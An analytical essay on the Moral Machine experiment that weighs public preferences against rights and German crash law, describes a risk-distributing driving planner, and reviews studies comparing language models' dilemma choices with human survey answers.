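Awad and colleagues, who designed the website, defend the modest view and want policy experts, rather than referendums, to resolve ethical trade-offs. Experts who know the public's preferences can follow them, use them to break a tie when they disagree, or reject them and prepare to explain why. The voting-based system of Noothigattu and colleagues applies the stronger view, but only to dilemmas that engineering and the law leave open. In those cases, the system uses the averaged weights to choose, and nobody reviews the choice.

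These views are closer than they look. If experts can't agree whether a car should favour passengers or pedestrians and they let a survey break the tie, the public has decided that question. The public's power then depends on how often the experts disagree.

### The case for asking the public

The case for using public preferences begins with the fact that manufacturers can't avoid choosing how their cars divide risk among road users. Awad and colleagues imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists under program A, or one passenger and 19 cyclists under program B. Both programs save 80 lives, but B gives cyclists almost no benefit. A manufacturer in effect chooses between such programs when it decides how much room its cars leave cyclists, even if nobody there considers the decision an ethical one.

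People disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so engineers who settle the choice with their own theory impose a disputed view on everyone who uses the road. A vote gives each person a say. Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers of the voting-based system, makes this argument in The Outline's *What would the average human do?* He describes the system as a proof of concept that isn't ready for deployment. He says that people sometimes make decisions he disagrees with, but that democracy works overall.

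A crowd might also judge better than its members. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues at Duke University, asks whether designers of AI systems that face moral choices must rely on ad hoc rules. The Outline quotes the researchers' suggestion that combining many people's moral views "may result in a morally better system than that of any individual human". One reason is that individual mistakes may cancel out. According to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

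This argument assumes that the dilemmas have correct answers, since otherwise there would be no mistakes to cancel out. Some supporters of voting would reject that assumption. It is compatible with people disagreeing about the answers, but as long as they disagree, nobody can check whether a typical respondent is right 60% or 40% of the time. Shared mistakes also don't cancel out, so someone without a common prejudice against homeless people would judge dilemmas involving them better than the crowd would.

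The argument from public acceptance can hold even if the public is wrong. Awad and colleagues fear that people will reject self-driving cars if nobody settles the ethical questions, delaying a technology that could save many lives. Suppose half of all drivers dislike a program so much that they keep their conventional cars. With the numbers above, about 60 people would die instead of 20. A regulator who considers the public's favourite rule slightly unjust might still adopt it to save those 40 lives.

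However, people may not buy the car they judge to be right. The Outline reports earlier research by Iyad Rahwan, one of the website's creators, which found that most people approve of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save others but would prefer not to ride in one. The Moral Machine records what people think a car should do, so cars designed to match those answers might not sell, even if the answers were measured perfectly.

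Awad and colleagues also use the answers to predict how people in different countries would react to a rule that puts jaywalkers at a disadvantage. They think it would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents in all five countries preferred to spare people who crossed legally, and differed only in how strongly they preferred it. The prediction is plausible but needs a separate test, such as asking people in each country how they would react to such a rule.

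### From opinion to permission

Critics of the Moral Machine often object that it draws conclusions about right and wrong from facts about opinion. Written out in full, the reasoning they attack looks like this:

1. Most people prefer cars that spare the young over the old.
2. If most people prefer a rule, society will accept cars that follow it.
3. If society accepts a rule, the rule is morally permissible.
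4. Manufacturers may therefore program cars to spare the young over the old.

The website's data support only the first premise. The second is a prediction that may fail for the reasons just given. The third is false, since societies have accepted slavery. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that crowdsourcing makes an AI system "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are".

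A defender can replace the third premise with the more careful claim that a fair vote makes a choice legitimate when people reasonably disagree about a rule and someone has to choose. A legitimate rule can still be wrong. People who voted against a tax may still think it unjust while agreeing that the government is entitled to collect it. Procaccia's appeal to democracy is more convincing when read as a claim about legitimacy.

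The Moral Machine website didn't meet the conditions for a fair vote. In an election, voters know what they are deciding, hear arguments from both sides and can reverse the decision later. A constitution usually protects some rights from the majority. Visitors to the website weren't deciding anything real, and the voting-based system treats people from all over the world as one electorate. A national referendum on rules for cars could meet most of these conditions, so this criticism applies to the website's data but not to every use of public preferences.

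### Can dilemmas test whether a car is ethical?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who treat survey answers as a standard of ethics misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper about abortion, where it was useful partly because readers had fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion.

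Most people think it is permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. Both actions exchange one life for five, so philosophers look for another difference that explains the reactions. Foot proposed that a duty not to harm people usually outweighs a duty to help them. According to LaCroix, such work supports only the conclusion that if you have these intuitions, this principle explains why. It doesn't show that the intuitions are correct.

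In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring performance on it. If the Moral Machine is the dataset, a program scores well by choosing what most respondents chose. LaCroix calls treating this as a score for ethics a category mistake, because it measures agreement with people and because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. He also warns that once researchers accept such a benchmark, a manufacturer could call its car ethical because it scored well.

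This is a good objection to how people might describe the results, but not to every use of the data. LaCroix includes Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model among his examples, but their test measures how well a model predicts respondents' choices, and those predictions can be right or wrong.

Some of the website's dilemmas do have right answers. In some, the choice is between hitting a person and hitting a cat, and a car that killed a child to save a cat would have a serious fault. Easy cases like these could therefore reveal some failures, although passing them wouldn't show that a car handles harder ones well.

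Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts, can say that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix concedes this, but objects that researchers often present their findings as facts about ethics itself. An anti-realist who openly presents the findings as a measure of acceptability avoids this criticism, but would still have to explain why the people who reject a rule should live with what others find acceptable.

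### Unreasoned answers and missing responsibility

Hubert Etienne objects mainly to how respondents reached their answers. As Rigley (2022) summarises his argument in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, visitors to the website gave their first reactions without working out what was right. People normally deal with moral questions through reasoning and debate, and adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. Etienne concludes that the answers are a poor basis for automated decisions.

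The average guess of how many sweets are in a jar may be close even if nobody used a good method, and someone can check it by counting the sweets. There is no similar way to check a moral answer, so the main evidence that it is a good one is the reasons people give for it, which a list of fitted weights does not contain.

Elections are a harder case for Etienne, because many voters follow a hunch and the result is still binding. But candidates argue in public beforehand, and the winners have to defend the laws they pass. Researchers could copy this by letting participants discuss the dilemmas before they answer and having a regulator defend the resulting rule. Etienne's objection therefore applies to quick, private answers like those on the Moral Machine website, but much less to views formed through discussion.

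Etienne also argues that automated ethical decisions break the chain of moral responsibility. A car isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible for its choices, but the people who decided in advance how it would behave can be. A manufacturer that installs a rule and a regulator that approves it are both responsible for what happens when a car follows it.

A vote makes it harder to say who is responsible. The manufacturer can claim that it only carried out the public's wishes, while each respondent contributed less than a millionth of the average and never saw the resulting rule. If a regulator had to adopt the weights publicly and give reasons, injured people could hold the regulator to account. Etienne's more general point, that machines can't be responsible, applies equally to a car that follows rules written by philosophers.

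He would leave ethical decisions to human drivers. Awad and colleagues think this wastes an opportunity, because a driver in a crash acts on reflex, while engineers can program a car to do what people think best when they aren't under pressure. They make the same point to critics who say that nobody in a real emergency would act as they did on the website. Their aim was to record what people believe a car should do, even if they form that belief in comfort and safety.

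### Equal rights to life

Another argument is that everyone has an equal right to life, which the state must protect without discriminating between groups. If cars always sacrifice an elderly person to save a child, elderly people receive less protection. A majority can't vote this right away, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. On this view, the state should forbid such a rule, however accurately it reflects public opinion.

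The voting-based system makes this problem worse than the survey results suggest. Respondents spared the young in about 75% of the age dilemmas, but a system that always selects the higher-valued alternative would spare them in every dilemma where only age differs. Even if the car instead chose at random, with a 75% chance of sparing the young, elderly people would still have a third of the young people's chance of survival.

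The better rights argument against a rule about age is that, unlike a rule about staying on course, it singles out a group in advance. Supporters of the rights argument sometimes instead compare a car programmed with an age rule to an unprogrammed car, in which they say each person would have a 50% chance. Real chances depend on where people are standing and what the driver does. If the car stays on course, for example, the person in front of it dies.

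The same reasoning doesn't rule out saving the greater number, because that rule counts every life equally and anyone might be in the larger group. Whether to favor people who cross lawfully is less clear. That preference depends on what people did rather than who they are, but death is a very harsh penalty for crossing on red, and a small child may not understand the signal.

Age also differs from sex and status because everyone who is old was once young. A permanent rule that favours the young would protect each person early in life and disadvantage them later, so it might treat everyone alike over a whole lifetime. But people who are already 80 when the rule begins would be disadvantaged without ever having been protected. This argument also does not justify a rule that prefers executives to homeless people, since most people will never belong to both groups.

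If the rights argument succeeds, it limits what any rule may contain, whoever writes it. Experts who decided to sacrifice the elderly would violate the same right as a majority that voted to do so. A system that used public preferences only for features such as the number of lives would not violate that right.

### Who chooses the features?

Procaccia told The Outline that the voting-based system would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who isn't a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. The designers made the last two rules possible by including criminals and homeless people among the features, though they didn't write the rules themselves. Etienne objects that age, gender and social status are morally irrelevant and that the website should never have let people decide based on them.

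Every model needs a list of features, so its designer cannot leave it entirely to the data whether sex, fitness or status may affect who lives. The designer accepts that they may by including them, and rules it out by omitting them, whatever the respondents think.

Removing a feature before fitting the model can shift part of its effect onto a related feature. Suppose respondents value a woman 0.4 above a man and add another 0.5 if she is pregnant. A pregnant woman then has an advantage of 0.9 over a man and 0.5 over a woman who is not pregnant. If the designer removes sex before fitting, the weight on pregnancy has to cover both comparisons. It will fall between 0.5 and 0.9, so it will include part of the preference for women. Fitting the full model first and then setting the weight on sex to zero keeps the weight on pregnancy at 0.5.

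Whether removing a feature overrides public preferences depends on how those preferences are measured. Ignoring sex and status contradicts the choices people make in Moral Machine dilemmas but agrees with what people say when asked directly. Even the direct answers conflict on age, so a designer who removes it has to tell many people that this isn't for the public to decide.

The designer then has to explain why the public may decide anything else. One reasonable answer is that rights restrict a vote without making it pointless, as they do in a constitutional democracy. But a designer who gives this answer can no longer claim that voting can replace agreement on moral principles, because someone has to say what the rights are.

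People could also vote on whether each feature should count. The system currently has no way to do this, and averaging handles principled objections badly. Suppose 60% of respondents believe that age must never count, and so give it a weight of zero, while 40% have a weight of 1.0 in favour of children. The average is 0.4, so the car will spare the child in every dilemma that differs only in age, even though most respondents reject the use of age. A separate vote on each dilemma wouldn't help either, because the 60% would presumably split evenly and leave the decision to the other 40%.

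A vote beforehand on whether age should count, like Freedman and colleagues' first survey about kidney patients, would let the majority decide. But a majority could also vote to count status or race, so principles would still have to limit the options.

### Moral choices inside the voting system

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that systems that combine people's views require someone to decide who takes part, how to measure their views and how to combine them. These decisions affect the outcome and need a moral justification. A vote therefore still depends on moral reasoning, but that reasoning is harder to see because it is part of the vote's design.

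They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In evaluation, the machine identifies the factors that matter and judges each option by them. In assessment, it works out which options are permissible. In the decision stage, it chooses among them.

Their example is a social media company deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it helps protect children but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it has the opposite effects and also gives the public access to an image in the public domain. Removal therefore has one point in its favour, and keeping the picture has two. If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, the company must keep the picture. If a single unfavourable point is enough to forbid an option, neither is permissible. The result depends on the rule for combining the points, even when the facts are the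 same.

In the voting-based system, the public only supplies the weights used in evaluation. The designers choose the factors, the respondents and the formula. The system has no assessment stage, so it treats every available alternative as permissible and selects the one with the highest value. Even the theorem that makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant depends on an earlier choice to average the weights, which matters at least as much.

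This argument is convincing, but the alternatives have the same problem. If experts make the rules, someone has to select them and decide how they settle disagreements. A designer could also give each moral theory a probability and calculate the expected value of every option, a method Baum and Slavkovik set out formally. Suppose the designer is 60% sure that age is irrelevant and 40% sure that a child has an advantage of 1.0. The expected advantage is 0.4, so the car always spares the child, although the designer thinks age probably doesn't matter. The view that age is irrelevant is overridden here for the same reason as the 60% of respondents were.

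Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions openly, let others challenge those assumptions, and revise the system in response. They don't conclude that designers should stop combining people's views.

### Principles first, then a vote

Defenders can use this advice to repair the system. Noothigattu and colleagues expect engineers to add ethical and legal principles, and these would supply the missing stage that Baum and Slavkovik call assessment. The principles would remove impermissible options and forbid the use of certain features, and the system would then use the public's weights to choose among the remaining options.

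A filter strong enough to satisfy the rights argument leaves the public much less to decide. It would exclude four of the nine preferences the website measured, those based on age, sex, fitness and status. The preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer are so widely shared that a vote is hardly necessary. That would leave the public to decide about lawful crossing and two weak preferences, for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

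The weights would still be useful when these features conflict. In the earlier example, each adult crossing on red counted for 0.4 of an adult crossing legally. A car with these weights would kill two adults crossing on red to save one crossing legally, but not three. Few people would have an exact ratio in mind before a survey, and many might reject this one if a regulator announced it. A regulator could show participants the consequences of their weights and let them revise their answers before any car used them.

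Informed stakeholders, like those in the food-donation project, could do this better than anonymous visitors. For cars, the stakeholders are harder to identify because almost everyone uses the road. Reserving seats on a panel for cyclists, older pedestrians and disabled people would include those most at risk, but someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that some people, such as a representative of an affected group, might also have the power to block a decision. A veto would protect that group even if others outnumbered it, which an average can't guarantee.

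Discussion would address much of Etienne's complaint about unreasoned votes, but not the argument from rights, because a well-informed group can still agree to sacrifice someone unfairly. Discussion may also end without agreement, and then the participants have to vote anyway. Awad and colleagues propose a longer process in which engineers explain what cars can do, scholars identify moral problems, social scientists measure what the public expects, and regulators monitor the cars and publish the results. The public can then react to how the cars behave. Awad and colleagues admit that reaching a consensus this way may be painfully slow.

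The public has its best claim to decide in cases like the choice between programs A and B. Both save the same number of lives, neither sorts people by age or status, and most people could be either in the car or on a bicycle. Experts have no special knowledge of how many cyclists' deaths are acceptable to save one passenger's life. But the Moral Machine's answers, which concern only deaths that are certain to happen, are no more than a starting point for this question, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge.

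## Do the law and vehicle engineering leave room for learned moral weights?

Since 2021, German law has barred driverless cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. This rules out weights on age, sex, fitness and status, but leaves more room for weights on the number of lives and on whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

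The law followed a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed in 2016 to develop guidelines. A former constitutional judge led the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on 20 rules, which had no legal force.

Rule 7 requires cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which matches the strongest preference in the Moral Machine data. Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It doesn't list social status, but a person's job or lack of a home is presumably a personal feature too.

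The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of lives should count. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The argument for such programming is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Suppose chance divides four people into a group of three and one person alone, and a car has to hit one side. If the car always spares the larger group, each of the four has a 25% risk of dying. If it chooses at random, each has a 50% risk. Sparing the larger group therefore lowers everyone's risk beforehand. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

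This argument depends on everyone benefiting equally, and someone who usually walks alone would benefit less. It fails for a rule that favours the young, because an 80-year-old knows beforehand that the rule puts them at a disadvantage.

The commission still refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. The commission considers an exception for cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

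In a typical Moral Machine dilemma, only the group in front of the car is in danger until the car swerves. On a strict reading of the report, a car heading for three people would not be allowed to swerve and kill one person in the other lane. A manufacturer who relied on the passage about general programming might conclude that the swerve is allowed.

Rule 8 raises a problem for any weights that engineers install in advance. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court that later considers the particular circumstances may find the driver not culpable. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into general instructions for a machine. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Learned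 weights face the same objection because they also settle the decision before the emergency.

The binding rule is in the German Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), which parliament amended in 2021. Section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
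- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

A car that doesn't meet these requirements can't get an operating permit. The section covers only driverless cars operating in an approved area. The Act has separate rules for cars in which a driver must be ready to take over, and those rules don't include the ban on weighting.

The regulation reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, as amended in May 2026, lets the licensing authority exempt test vehicles from section 1e. The government's bill to the Bundestag, the German parliament, also let military, police and rescue vehicles depart from the technical requirements where their tasks made this strictly necessary. These exemptions are general, and nothing suggests that they are meant to let such vehicles distinguish between people by age.

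| Preference in the Moral Machine data | Ethics Commission (2017) | Road Traffic Act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Requires it | Human life has the highest priority |
| More lives over fewer | Perhaps acceptable as a general policy, but no offsetting of victims | No explicit rule |
| Young over old | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Women over men, fit over unfit | Forbids it | Forbids it |
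| Higher over lower status | Forbids it, if status is a personal feature | Forbids it, if status is a personal characteristic |
| Lawful over unlawful crossing | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Unclear | No explicit rule |
| Staying on course | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

The commission supports two principles that can conflict. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them, which seems to protect pedestrians. But the commission also rejects any duty on a car's occupants to give up their own lives. Its position is therefore unclear when a car can avoid pedestrians only by hitting a barrier and killing its passengers.

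The German rules exclude the same four preferences as the argument from equal rights, but also leave it doubtful whether a voting-based system could use the number of lives.

### Rules outside Germany

A paper by the Bundestag's research service (2026) describes Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving. Rules elsewhere tend to set a general level of safety instead of specifying how a car should choose between people.

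*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) reports that an expert group advising the European Commission in 2020 made 20 recommendations and treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. The group called for shared ethical principles on risk and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. This agrees with the weak public preference for pedestrians over passengers, but the group based its position on how exposed people are to injury, while Moral Machine participants chose whose death was preferable. The group's recommendations are not binding.

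Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself has no formula for choosing between victims by age, number or status. A United Nations framework that Geisslinger and colleagues quote is just as general, requiring that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk".

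### How a vehicle chooses a path

Most of the Moral Machine's features would be of little use to a car even if the law allowed them, because the car can't observe them. As LaCroix explains, a self-driving car combines data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors. Its software detects, classifies and locates objects, and predicts how they will move. It may distinguish a pedestrian from a truck, and perhaps a small child from an adult, but it can't recognise a doctor or a homeless person.

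Self-driving software can get even basic categories wrong. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept changing its classification of her. Moral Machine respondents had to decide how much an unlawful crossing should count against someone, but the software in the Tempe car made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

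A car's planner is the software that determines where the car goes next. It typically generates many possible paths, assigns each a penalty and selects the path with the lowest penalty. The penalty can include travel time, comfort and the risk of a collision. Risk is usually the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, so a likely scrape and an unlikely serious crash can have the same risk.

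### A planner that distributes risk

The planner designed by Geisslinger and colleagues counts the risk to everyone on the road. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. It generates possible paths and calculates the risk of each path to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. One condition for the highest level is that the risk stays below a maximum acceptable value.
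3. It calculates the costs of the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where other road users will go. It gives a most likely path surrounded by a two-dimensional bell curve. Severity comes from a formula that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash records. It first calculates how abruptly a collision would change the speed of road user A when A collides with B:

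Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car with a mass of 1,500 kg and a speed of 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who is crossing at a right angle at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together have a mass of 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6.

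A logistic curve, the same shape as in the choice models, then converts the change in speed and the area of impact into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. Separate versions cover people inside vehicles and unprotected people such as cyclists, so the planner can give the cyclist a much higher harm score than the car's passenger without any information about who either of them is.

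Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and sex out of the harm score. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a planner that used age only to predict injuries would often protect them more, whereas Moral Machine respondents favoured the young.

When at least one path is fully valid, the planner adds the costs of risk, comfort and travel time. Otherwise, it considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

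risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount.

The first term, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, favours a low total risk. The equality principle compares every pair of road users and favours paths on which their risks are similar. The maximin principle is based on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, adjusted by an exponent γ of at least 1. The last term reduces the penalty for endangering people who are responsible for the danger. The fifth principle is the limit on acceptable risk in step 2, which can, for example, make the car stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking.

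Suppose the car has two valid paths past a cyclist, the worst possible injury is the same on both, and nobody is at fault:

| | Close to the cyclist | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Average risk | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| Difference in risk | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the last two rows | 1.30% | 0.65% |

A planner that minimised average risk would pass close to the cyclist. One that gave equal weight to average risk and equality would stay further away, although the total risk would be slightly higher.

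The responsibility discount gives each person a number r, from 0 to just under 1, which is the share of their risk that the planner ignores in the first term. A road user who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r. Drivers also get a small r whatever they do, because heavy, fast vehicles are more dangerous than pedestrians. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. However, the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

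Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner should never gain by endangering a responsible person. This requires dividing the discount by the number of road users, as is done for the average risk, but the formula in their preprint omits this step. With four road users, each person's risk enters the average with a factor of 0.25. An undivided discount of 0.5 would outweigh this, so the first and last terms together would reward the planner for putting the responsible person in more danger.

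### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared their planner with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

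The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better for every group than the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical one. They still faced more risk than the car's occupants because a collision would injure them more severely.

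The planner estimated these risks itself and was designed to reduce them, so the injuries in simulated crashes are a more independent test. In these crashes, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between estimated risk and simulated harm to the small number of crashes and to inaccurate risk estimates. The simulations show that a planner can distribute estimated risk differently, but they are weak evidence that this would prevent injuries.

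The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), where the planner was developed, announced that road tests would follow with its research vehicle EDGAR. Fairness is still hard to measure in any test. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), driving ethics is hard to define objectively and therefore hard to measure and control. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk.

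### Where learned weights could fit

Engineering alone can't determine many of the numbers such a planner needs, including the weights on the principles, the responsibility values and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues think a social consensus should determine the final values, which they don't propose themselves. They expect that countries and individuals may want different values, and they plan to study users' preferences. Public opinion could therefore help set a planner's weights without reference to age or status.

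The Moral Machine's answers could supply few of these numbers. The responsibility value, r, is the closest match. In the earlier example, an adult crossing on red counted for 0.4 of an adult crossing legally, which corresponds to an r of 0.6. But that weight came from choices in which deaths were certain, and people might not want a car to accept 60% of the extra risk to a jaywalker in everyday traffic.

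When a dilemma has people on both sides, the answers provide no information about how much weight people give to equality of risk or to the worst possible harm. Suppose one person is on one side and three are on the other. Whichever side dies, there are three pairs in which one person dies and the other survives, so the equality term is the same. For groups of sizes a and b, the number of such pairs is always a × b. The worst possible harm is also the same, because someone dies either way.

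A suitable question would use probabilities. For example, respondents could choose either a 5% risk of death for each of two people or a 9% risk for one of them and none for the other. Anyone who chose the first option would accept a higher total risk for the sake of equality.

### Are crash dilemmas too rare to matter?

A real crash resembles a Moral Machine dilemma only if the car can't stop, can predict who will die on each path, and still has enough control to choose. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues (2021) argue that such dilemmas have limited use for engineers and lawyers. They would rather test whether a car shows common sense in realistic driving situations. The German ethics commission wants engineers to prevent dilemmas, for example by making cars drive defensively and improving their brakes.

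This is a good reason to spend more effort on perception and braking than on choosing victims. Designers still need a rule, because a car will do something in a dilemma even if they never considered the situation. LaCroix, who otherwise criticises the use of dilemmas, accepts that a machine must be able to react to them, however rare they are.

A better reply to the rarity argument is Shariff's point that cars constantly shift risk between road users. *Autonomous driving: new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from TUM's ethics institute (IEAI), makes the same point about braking and distance. Suppose a fleet overtakes a million cyclists a day, and each manoeuvre has a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist. That amounts to between three and four deaths a year. If leaving more room halved the risk to cyclists but put passengers closer to oncoming traffic, the fleet's designers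 would have to decide how to weigh the cyclists' safety against the passengers'.

Planners already contain moral weights. A planner that minimises only its own car's risk gives everyone else's safety a weight of zero. The weight on travel time also has moral consequences. If a planner accepts an extra one in a million chance of killing a cyclist to save two seconds, it accepts one expected death for every two million seconds, or about 23 days, of travel time saved. The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not include such trade-offs.

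The reply therefore shows that cars need weights, but not that the Moral Machine's weights are the right ones. In ordinary traffic, German regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake for children and elderly people, and driverless cars have to follow the rules for drivers. The law thus gives both groups extra protection before an emergency, but forbids weighing their lives differently from other people's when a crash is unavoidable.

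### What manufacturers have said

No manufacturer or operator is publicly known to have used Moral Machine weights in a vehicle. The website's designers do not consider their data sufficient for this purpose, and Procaccia described the voting-based system as a proof of concept.

Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, has publicly rejected weighing lives. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager appeared to tell the magazine *Car and Driver* that the brand's self-driving cars would prioritize their occupants. Daimler replied that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It said its engineers were concentrating on avoiding dilemmas entirely.

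That statement rules out explicit weights on people, but a planner can still favour occupants through the distances it keeps and the risks it accepts. Outsiders would need to see a company's cost function, or test its cars extensively, to find out how the cars distribute risk in practice.

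## What does it show when a language model agrees with the crowd?

AI researchers also use the Moral Machine data to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, they have given models descriptions of dilemmas and compared the models' choices with those of the website's visitors. Some researchers treat a close match as a sign of human-like moral judgement.

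### From scenarios to a distance

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, began with four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The method has four steps:

1. Generate random scenarios by the website's rules and describe the two outcomes in words, as "Case 1" and "Case 2".
2. Ask the model which case is better for autonomous driving, and discard any answer that doesn't pick one.
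3. Calculate nine AMCEs from the remaining answers, as Awad and colleagues did for people.
4. Measure the distance between the model's nine values and the human ones.

This is the ordinary straight-line distance, in nine dimensions instead of two or three:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²),

where m is the model's AMCE for an attribute and h is the human one. A model that missed every human value by 0.2 would have a distance of 0.6. So would a model that matched eight values exactly and missed the ninth by 0.6.

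Takemoto used 50,000 scenarios per model, or 10,000 for GPT-4 because of the cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human values, and PaLM 2 was furthest away. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups over larger ones. When Takemoto prompted it for reasons, it often generated the explanation that its choice would cause fewer deaths, even when that choice sacrificed the larger group.

GPT-4 leaned the same way as people on most attributes, but more strongly. Takemoto suggests that language models may make more uncompromising decisions than people do. But the human values are averages over many people. If 80% of respondents always spare humans over pets and 20% always spare the pets, the AMCE is 0.6, even though every respondent is uncompromising. A model with an AMCE of 0.9 may be no more rigid than a single person. The format may also contribute to the difference, since the models read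 descriptions of the dilemmas, and visitors who did so also had stronger preferences.

### How close is close?

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models, the newest from late 2024. Their distances are hard to interpret without a reference point, and a coin provides one. A model that chose at random would have nine AMCEs of zero. The human values are roughly 0.6 for sparing humans and for sparing more lives, 0.5 for the young, 0.4 for lawful crossing, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, and 0.1 or less for the other three. The coin's distance from people is therefore

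√(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.06²) ≈ 1.1.

| Model or hypothetical rule | Distance from the human values |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, various versions | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama 3 to 3.3, largest versions | 0.7–0.8 |
| Hypothetical: always spares humans, larger groups and the young, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9–1.0 |
| Hypothetical: always tosses a coin | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
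| Hypothetical: always spares the group that most respondents favour in all six character contrasts | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, two smaller versions | 2.0 |

The median distance was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open models, which anyone can download. A typical open model was therefore no closer to people than random coin flips would be.

A model can also do worse than the coin by always siding with the majority. The rule at 1.6 always spares women over men and athletes over large people, as most respondents did, but its AMCEs of 1 for sex and fitness are far from the human values of 0.1 and 0.2. To score well, a model has to vary its answers about as much as a divided population does.

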